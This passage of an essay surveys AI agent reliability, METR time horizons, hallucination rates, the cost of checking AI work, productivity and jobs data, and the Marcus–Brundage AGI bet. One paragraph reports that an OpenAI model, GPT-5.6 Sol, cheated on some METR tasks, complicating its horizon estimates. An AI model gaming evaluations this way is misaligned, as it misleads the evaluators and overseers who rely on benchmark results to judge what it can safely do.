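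In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Hamilton (2026) in which the failure rate may rise or fall during a task. In this model, the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. An agent would therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, but worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, GPT-5's 99% horizon shrinks from two minutes to about seven seconds.

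The seven-second estimate of the 99% horizon is very uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. The figure that matters most for work where mistakes have serious consequences is therefore uncertain, probably by a factor of 20 or more.

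### Running the same task again

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A falling rate would suggest that agents settle into a task and recover from mistakes.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one. Its average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds at 81% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones, which averages to 42.5%. If every task had the same 55% chance of success per hour, the agent would complete only 30% of two-hour tasks. It therefore seems to fail less as it goes on, although its failure rate is constant within each task.

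Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The horizon at which four runs out of four succeed should also be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data.

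Agents are thus more consistent from run to run than a constant failure rate implies. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises during a task. In the newer data, whether it appears to rise depends on how METR obtained the human times. Human time may also be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI. Runs launched together can share a technical fault, which makes agents look more consistent than they are, but the result for the five models came from runs in separate batches.

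The consistency also appears in the raw results. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites a finding by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

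An average success rate of 50% can describe an agent that has an even chance of succeeding at every task, or one that reliably completes half the tasks and fails the rest. The agents METR tested are closer to the second kind, which is better for users if they can tell in advance which tasks the agent will complete. Marcus complained that users of GPT-4 could not predict this.

### Week-long tasks and in-house work

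METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), and the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. In Ord's original model, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate per minute of work. At this pace, the failure rate would fall to a tenth of its current value in a year.

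The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the horizon also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

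Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to estimate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some tasks: 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of them robust.

Agents also do worse when no program can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it occasionally misread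 nuanced instructions and misjudged which information mattered in an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The gap is much larger in data from inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. The equivalent figures from OpenAI and Google for their own employees' work were about 12 and 9 minutes. In a fairer comparison, where both figures describe the same model, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam considers the objection that some requests may have been impossible to fulfill. But even a fraction of that gap would mean that METR's horizons greatly overstate how long an agent can be trusted with ordinary, messy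 work.

### Guessing instead of declining

Hallucinations are a different kind of error, because a model could avoid many of them by admitting that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model could not answer correctly and reports the share on which it guessed as the model's hallucination rate.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Suppose one model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines four. Its hallucination rate is 60%. Another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on six and declines 54, so its rate is 10%, even though both models made six false statements. A user who wants to know how often a model is wrong therefore also needs its accuracy.

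Training a model to decline more often would lower its hallucination rate without new knowledge, a larger network or a symbolic system. However, the model might then decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

### What scale and checking can remove

Errors have fallen as models have grown, but size is only part of the reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Ord said that halving a language model's remaining prediction error takes about a million times as much computing power. If so, scaling alone would soon become unaffordable. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's prediction error on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods may explain much of the change. Prediction error also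 does not measure whether a model can complete a task without mistakes. METR's horizons, which do measure completed tasks, reflect training by reward and better harnesses as well as size.

Checking each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. If each step fails 1% of the time, and a checker catches nine in ten errors so that the agent can retry those steps, the failure rate per step drops to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Compilers and proof checkers can check steps with little compute.

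A model that checks its own work is less dependable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes tests in which models changed correct answers to wrong ones when asked to reconsider. It also cites experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. This happened in models that answer directly, but Qwen3's accuracy in reasoning mode was still fairly stable at turn 100, which is some evidence that training can reduce the compounding of errors.

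Retrying whole tasks removes only the failures that vary from run to run. If an agent had an even chance on every two-hour task, six attempts and a perfect checker would raise its success rate from 50% to 98%. But GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, six attempts would raise its success rate to only about 66%. The tasks it failed every time would need a better model, a different tool or a person. Six failures don't prove that a seventh attempt would fail too, but they suggest that success by retrying could take many more attempts.

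This makes the outlier argument more precise than Marcus's version. Rare situations are likely to cause consistent failures, because the same gaps in the model's training affect every attempt. Checking and retrying also require a way to recognize wrong answers. Waymo's cars can refer uncertain situations to a person, and a coding agent can run the tests, but the models that designed evaluations for METR had no comparable way to detect that their designs were useless.

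## What unreliability has meant for AI's economic effect

Checking for wrong answers takes time and money, which can decide whether an unreliable system is worth using. Suppose a person charges 100 for a task. An AI system does it for 5 and succeeds 80% of the time. Someone checks every result, and a person redoes the failures, which adds 20 on average. If checking costs 20, the total is 5 + 20 + 20 = 45, less than half the original price. If checking costs 90, the total is 115 and the AI goes unused, although it is equally accurate. The AI saves money only if checking costs less than 75.

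A more accurate model doesn't help much as long as someone still checks everything. If checking costs 90, the total cost is still 96 at a 99% success rate. Users save much more when they can stop checking, and whether they can depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake does. If each unnoticed mistake costs 1,000, unchecked work costs 205 on average at an 80% success rate but only 15 at 99%. AI could therefore have little effect in a field for years and then spread quickly.

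Users can also check selectively if they know which answers to doubt. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all of a tool's output when it did not indicate its confidence. When the tool had to cite sources and state its confidence, they could safely skip about half. In the example above, that would cut the average checking cost from 90 to about 44 and the total to 69, which would make the AI worth using. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the share reviewers had to check only slightly further, took 2.3 times as long, and let through more errors than the study allowed.

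*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it. Chatbots and image generators caught on early because users can usually judge the output at a glance. But the paper expects competition to push firms to skip checking rather than avoid AI. Book publishing may be an early example. Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel which found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

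Most jobs also consist of many tasks. Errors accumulate from one task to the next, and the tasks AI can't speed up limit how much time it saves even if it makes no errors. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI halves that time, the week's work shrinks by only 15%. It shrinks by less if the new code takes longer to review.

### Controlled trials

Economists have measured AI's effect most directly by comparing people who have an AI tool with people who don't. Imas summarizes many such studies, including these:

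| Work | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support at a software firm | 5,172 agents | 14–15% more problems solved per hour, and 30–35% more for less experienced agents |
| Programming at three companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more completed pull requests (proposed changes to a program) |
| Consulting tasks within GPT-4's abilities | 758 consultants | 12% more tasks completed, 25% faster |
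| A consulting task beyond GPT-4's abilities | The same consultants | Performance 19 percentage points worse |
| Running a small business in Kenya | 640 owners | No significant average effect on revenue or profit |
| Breast cancer screening in Sweden | 105,934 women | 44% fewer readings of scans, and 338 cancers found instead of 262 |

On the task GPT-4 couldn't do, the consultants did worse with it than without it because they didn't catch its errors. In the programming trials, the share of code that compiled successfully also fell by 5.5 percentage points. The Swedish result is encouraging for medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm. Two people normally read each scan, and AI reduced the amount of human checking without making the readings less accurate.

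METR ran a smaller trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on programs they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may therefore be far off.

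Later that year, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 developers. AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten who had taken part before and by 4% for the newcomers, though both results were also consistent with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Because the trial missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low.

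### Paid freelance work

A tool that helps a worker may still be unable to do the job alone. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* figures, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

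When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported on an update in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now lists scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models account for only part of the rise, because they also had better harnesses, including a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. All three models predate GPT-6 Astra.

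At these success rates, most clients would not save money. An AI that succeeds on 15.8% of projects avoids a $580 fee about one time in six, or about $92 per project on average. Running the AI and checking its work would have to cost less than that, and the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project for running costs alone. However, a professional might save time by starting from a failed draft.

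Checking AI work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human verdicts on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right software to notice the flaw, and current agents are still poor at operating such software.

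AI's success rate on the index was no lower for projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizons for coding don't carry over to this wider range of work. High scores would not mean that AI could replace whole professions either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work.

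### What firms report

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 executives in which more than half of the firms had invested in AI. The answers implied that AI had raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and highly skilled services and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. The executives believed the gains were substantially larger and expected them to roughly double in 2026.

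Companies mostly describe AI's benefits as still to come. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyzes about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls. Of the sentences that link AI to productivity, about 95% concern future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, had found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, though firms reported a median gain of around 30% in two specific uses.

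### The national totals

Whether such gains count as modest depends on the standard. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, and so raises productivity for many years. Carollo and colleagues think AI probably qualifies. People who forecast advanced AI usually reserve "transformative" for a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. EIG, an American research group, considers a scenario in which productivity growth rises lastingly from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. Output per hour would then double in about 32 years instead of 47, which would be a great success for an ordinary technology but not transformative in this sense.

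The totals so far are well below the stronger standard. US output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone, but single quarters vary widely.

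Marcus prefers a less flattering measure. When Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote that the global economy had "scarcely budged" because of AI, he cited a post about the San Francisco Fed's estimates of total factor productivity. This is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the growth in labor and capital, so it shows whether the economy is getting more from the same resources. The bank also subtracts an estimate of how much harder firms are working their staff and machines, which it calls utilization. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* page gives these annualized growth rates:

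| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% |
| Utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% |
| Productivity adjusted for utilization | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% |

Over the full year, total factor productivity grew 1.1%, while the utilization-adjusted measure fell 0.42%. Marcus is right that these figures show no AI boom. But they cover only American business, not the global economy, and the fall comes entirely from the utilization adjustment, which is an estimate. Investing in AI can also lower measured productivity at first, because a new data center counts as capital as soon as it is running and staff time spent learning to use AI counts as labor, but the benefits may come years later.

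Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent growth in output per hour. Imas thinks AI is starting to contribute, and reports that Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, now agrees. Carollo and colleagues attribute the growth mostly to causes older than generative AI. EIG notes that the growth began when AI investment was still small, although this doesn't rule out a later contribution. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026), at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, had to estimate its effect indirectly. Their main model linked AI to higher productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI had spread.

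Productivity is growing much faster in one small part of the economy. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, rose 13.7% in the year to mid-2026. The average increase since 2010 was 7.7%. However, the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and some of the increase may reflect data centers' sales of AI services rather than gains from using them.

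Productivity statistics also miss much of what people gain from free chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is well under 1% of US output, so including it would not change those statistics much.

### Jobs

If AI were already doing a large share of human work, employment in the affected occupations should have fallen noticeably. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's SIEPR, concludes that the overall effect is probably small, though AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling to find work. Brookings considers it premature to say that AI has harmed particular groups. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

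Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. This is a small fraction of all layoffs, since American employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. The count also depends on the reasons companies give, and AI may sound better to investors than weak sales.

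The most detailed study of wages and hours comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, Imas reports. Where employers provided a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 2%. Workers may have overestimated the savings, as METR's developers did, or used the time for other tasks. The records end before capable coding agents became common.

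### Software, where checking is cheaper

In software, by contrast, AI now generates 75% of new code at Google, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and engineers approve it, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). At the payments company Stripe, agents produce more than 1,300 accepted pull requests a week that contain no human-written code. At Anthropic, Claude Code writes all of its own code, according to its lead engineer.

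Compilers and tests make code easy to check. Agents are especially well suited to rewriting an existing program in another language, because the old version's tests show whether the new one behaves the same way. In 2026, engineers used agents to rewrite very large programs in weeks.

But these shares of code measure how much AI writes, not how much more software companies produce or how useful it is. Tests miss many faults, so someone still has to read important changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) observes that companies often budget for AI licenses before they budget for checking the results, and the backlog moves from writing code to reviewing it. Output targets can hide this backlog. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed, a goal they could partly meet by splitting the same work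 into smaller changes.

Agents for other office work have lagged behind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools."

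### Errors, slow adoption or missing skills

Slow adoption could explain most of the modest totals even if AI worked well wherever people used it. If AI raised output by 15%, about the gain in customer support, on a tenth of all work, total output would rise by only 1.5%. Spread over several years, that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Training is also lagging. Imas cites a survey in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained in AI. Computers also took time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived in the 1990s.

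In the freelance tests, missing skills explain more of the failures than random errors do. The agents had up to 24 hours and a critic to catch their mistakes, and still fell short on most projects. The agent that could not get past a drop-down menu also lacked a basic skill. A better checker would keep the client from paying for inadequate work, but would not get the work done.

Unreliability probably explains where firms adopt AI better than it explains why the totals are so small. Coding agents have spread fast, and machines can check much of their work, which fits the cost example. But there is also plenty of code to train on, AI companies have worked especially hard on coding, and programmers adopt new tools readily, so automated checking may not be the main reason. The surveys don't show how many firms avoid AI because they can't trust it and how many just haven't got round to using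 it.

The totals therefore only weakly support Marcus's view that the technology is fundamentally limited. They would look much the same if AI were capable but firms had only begun to use it, and the San Francisco Fed's figures end in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Better evidence would come from firms that have used AI heavily for several years in work that is expensive to check, such as legal advice or engineering design. If their productivity still hadn't risen, slow adoption could not explain it.

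## The bets on general AI and where they stand

A bet has a deadline and, unlike economic figures, can be directly about AI's abilities. Marcus has offered three bets to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and xAI, and Musk accepted none. Marcus also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that runs until the end of 2027.

### Three offers to Elon Musk

In 2022 Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. He and Ernest Davis drew up five tasks, and AI would have to do at least three of them to count as AGI:

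- watch a film and explain who the characters are, what drives them and where they clash
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond its literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together
- turn any written proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a proof checker can verify

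The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa then matched the stake, and other supporters brought the pool to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). The futurist Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet online beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, but Musk didn't answer.

Marcus might well have lost. In early January 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. They put the novel at 99% and the proofs at 90%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

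Marcus's next offer was much safer. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising the stake to $10 million. Marcus told Musk this in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. A few days later he explained why he would not have taken Musk's side. As he understood the claim, AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so a single counterexample would refute it. He listed eleven things ordinary people do, such as babysitting in an unfamiliar home, and three that only exceptional people do. He thought AI might manage a few of them by the deadline, but not all. Musk's office did not reply when the Wall Street Journal asked about the bet, and the deadline passed without any such AI.

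On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* lists coding, research, writing, legal work and design among the jobs he had in mind. Marcus again offered a $1 million bet and had received no response when he wrote about it two days later.

Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his own forecasts. Even $10 million is very little money to him, and accepting would have given a critic a lot of publicity. The two later claims were also so sweeping that Marcus could have won both bets while being badly wrong about the pace of AI. For example, Musk would have lost even if an AI matched experts at nearly everything but wrote mediocre novels.

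### The terms of the Brundage bet

On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage published the terms of their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years there, where his last role was senior adviser for AGI readiness. He wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks come from the 2022 offer and the other six from Marcus's 2024 lists. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking, so that the result would not depend on progress in robotics.

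| Task | Human skill it calls for |
|---|---|
| Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably, including what it only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
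| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Exceptional |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Exceptional |
| Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Exceptional |
| Convert arbitrary written proofs into a form a computer can check | Exceptional |

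AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Both sides must agree on the judges, who will have broad discretion and may take months to decide. Under the terms, AI passes a task if doing it is technically feasible with modest resources, set at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI can therefore pass a task that no company has attempted, if the judges are convinced that it could do it.

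Marcus and Brundage later clarified two tasks. The biographies and obituaries must match those in the New York Times in length and quality. For the proofs, AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The papers may rely only on results already in libraries of formal mathematics, or on results that can be traced back to those libraries with limited extra reading. The change to the proof task came out of a discussion between Davis, who had framed the task, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had objected to the framing.

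### What the odds imply

Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. To expect to break even, Brundage needs to be about 91% confident (20,000/22,000) that AI will do eight of the tasks.

The same odds favor Marcus as long as his chance of losing is below 91%, so he could accept them whether he was almost certain of winning or thought he would probably lose. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the terms include a note that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They are an imperfect measure even of Brundage's confidence, because both men have promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens, and the result decides only who chooses the charity for the loser's money.

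The threshold of eight makes the bet harder for Brundage than the individual tasks might suggest. If AI had an 80% chance at each task, and the tasks were independent, the probabilities would be:

| Tasks done | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly 8 | 30.2% |
| Exactly 9 | 26.8% |
| All 10 | 10.7% |
| 8 or more | 67.8% |

If the tasks were independent, AI would need about an 89% chance of success at each one, including the Pulitzer-caliber book, to reach 91% overall. They are not really independent, since a better model would help with most of them and strict judges would make all of them harder. If AI had an 80% chance at each task and would either succeed at all of them or fail at all of them, the overall chance would also be 80%.

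In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave AI a 96% chance of doing three of his 2022 tasks. This is consistent with the 83% because AI had until 2030 to do them, and the tasks did not include writing a prizewinning book.

These odds are now nearly two years old, and forecasters have generally been too cautious since. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and those who slightly overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, a week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, forecasters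 still expected one in 2035.

### Novels, films, obituaries and briefs

On September 2, 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved, out of the ten, "still looks to be approximately zero." He wrote this before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results of October and November.

The novel task is probably the easiest of the ten. A whole novel fits into the prompt of a current model, so the model can look back at the text. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, judged that AI could perhaps already pass it at the end of 2025. The judges would need a newly published book, because a model may have learned the plot of an older one from reviews. They would also have to decide how many mistakes "reliably" allows. The language models that lost track of items in the middle of a list were older and smaller, but a novel with forty minor characters could expose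 a similar weakness in a newer model.

A film adds pictures, sound and timing, so success with novels does not guarantee success with films. Judges could test the vague-sounding criterion of knowing when to laugh by comparing the moments a model marks as funny with the moments when a cinema audience laughed.

Marcus's main complaint in September was that AI still makes things up, which people usually avoid doing. This matters most for the obituaries and the legal briefs. An obituary might contain 50 facts. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 61% of its obituaries will have no errors. At 99.9%, about 95% will. The budget is more than enough for checking, since a second program could compare every sentence with its source several times for far less than $1 million. Marcus is describing the chatbots people use, and those could keep inventing facts even if a more expensive system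 passed the task.

Invented cases should be even easier to catch, because a program can look up every citation in a legal database. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, which a lookup would have caught. But a lookup does not show whether a real case supports the argument, and a brief based on misread cases is not very persuasive.

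### Games and long programs

Evidence conflicts on how well AI handles new games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game, and reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 with the better of two harnesses. Those environments resemble small puzzle games, so the result is close to what the bet requires. But the bet covers "almost any" video game, including fast three-dimensional ones in which a player can't stop for a minute to think.

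For software, the best evidence is MirrorCode, a set of very long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed one of them in 14 hours for $251, about one four-thousandth of the bet's computing budget. Epoch and METR estimated that the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. No model could yet do the hardest tasks.

The main obstacle to the coding task is thus now the "bug-free" requirement rather than length, because tests miss some faults. If the judges take "bug-free" literally, AI could fail, though very few human programmers could reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. AI will very likely pass if the judges ask only for the quality of good professional software.

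### Proofs, discoveries and prizes

Of the exceptional tasks, AI has made the most progress on converting proofs. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not quite meet the bet's terms, because Alpöge and Claude were not converting a paper that someone else had written. The Lean proofs that OpenAI published with some of its October papers come closer to meeting them, but OpenAI could choose which ones to complete first.

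Requiring 20 out of 20 is a severe test. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of nearly 97% to have an even chance. The task also requires converting the written proof, so a system that proved the same theorem in a different way might not count. OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes equations differed from its paper in this way. Still, the judges will choose papers that build on existing libraries, and AI has a year left to improve.

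Whether AI has made a Nobel-caliber discovery depends largely on how the judges interpret that phrase. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results that AI helped produce within ten days in November. They include a candidate theory of quantum gravity and a proposed new definition of the Standard Model of particle physics, but physicists have not had time to assess either. VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Marcus argues that a true AGI would not have needed Alpöge's guidance to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

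OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better candidate, because most of the October results needed only a single prompt and this one introduced a new construction. A strict judge could object that there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judge could also object that OpenAI chose the problem, but human scientists also get credit for solving problems that others posed.

The book and the screenplay look furthest from being achieved. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster graded predictions about creative work with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. Both models' assessments were that AI could probably make a simple visual novel, a story told as a computer game, from a one-paragraph prompt, but clearly could not yet make one better than an admired one. Visual novels are not Pulitzer-caliber books, and AI models are questionable judges of AI writing, but the gap between competent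 and excellent work is probably similar.

If AI does all six of the ordinary and expert tasks and also converts the proofs, Brundage has seven and needs one more. The judges' view of one mathematical proof could decide the bet. If the tasks are independent and the chance is 90% for each of those seven, 50% for the discovery, and 10% each for the book and the screenplay, he wins about 32% of the time. These numbers are only guesses, but they show why Marcus can still be the favorite even if his count of "approximately zero" soon looks badly out of date.

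### Talent and symbols

Only some of the tasks bear on the neurosymbolic critique. Following a novel or a film requires a record of who is where and what they know, which is what Marcus means by a cognitive model. Playing a new video game tests whether a system can handle situations unlike those in its training. The obituaries, briefs and long programs test whether it can avoid mistakes when there are many chances to make them. Repeated failure at any of these would support what Marcus has said about neural networks since the 1990s.

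The book, the screenplay and the discovery mostly test exceptional talent. Almost nobody can write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, but that doesn't show that most people lack variable binding. One reader commented on the terms of the bet that these three tasks verge on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. If AI does the other seven tasks and fails these, Marcus wins the bet, but the result would give little support to his theory.

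A win for Brundage would not refute the theory either, because the terms allow any kind of AI system. A model that looks up its cases in a database and checks its proofs with Lean is a hybrid. Its success would fit Marcus's view of how to build AI and count only against his view of how long it will take. The proof conversion task can't distinguish hybrids from pure deep learning, because the output has to go through a proof checker. The judges could learn more by recording which tasks the model can do without tools.

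### Daniel Litt's early concession

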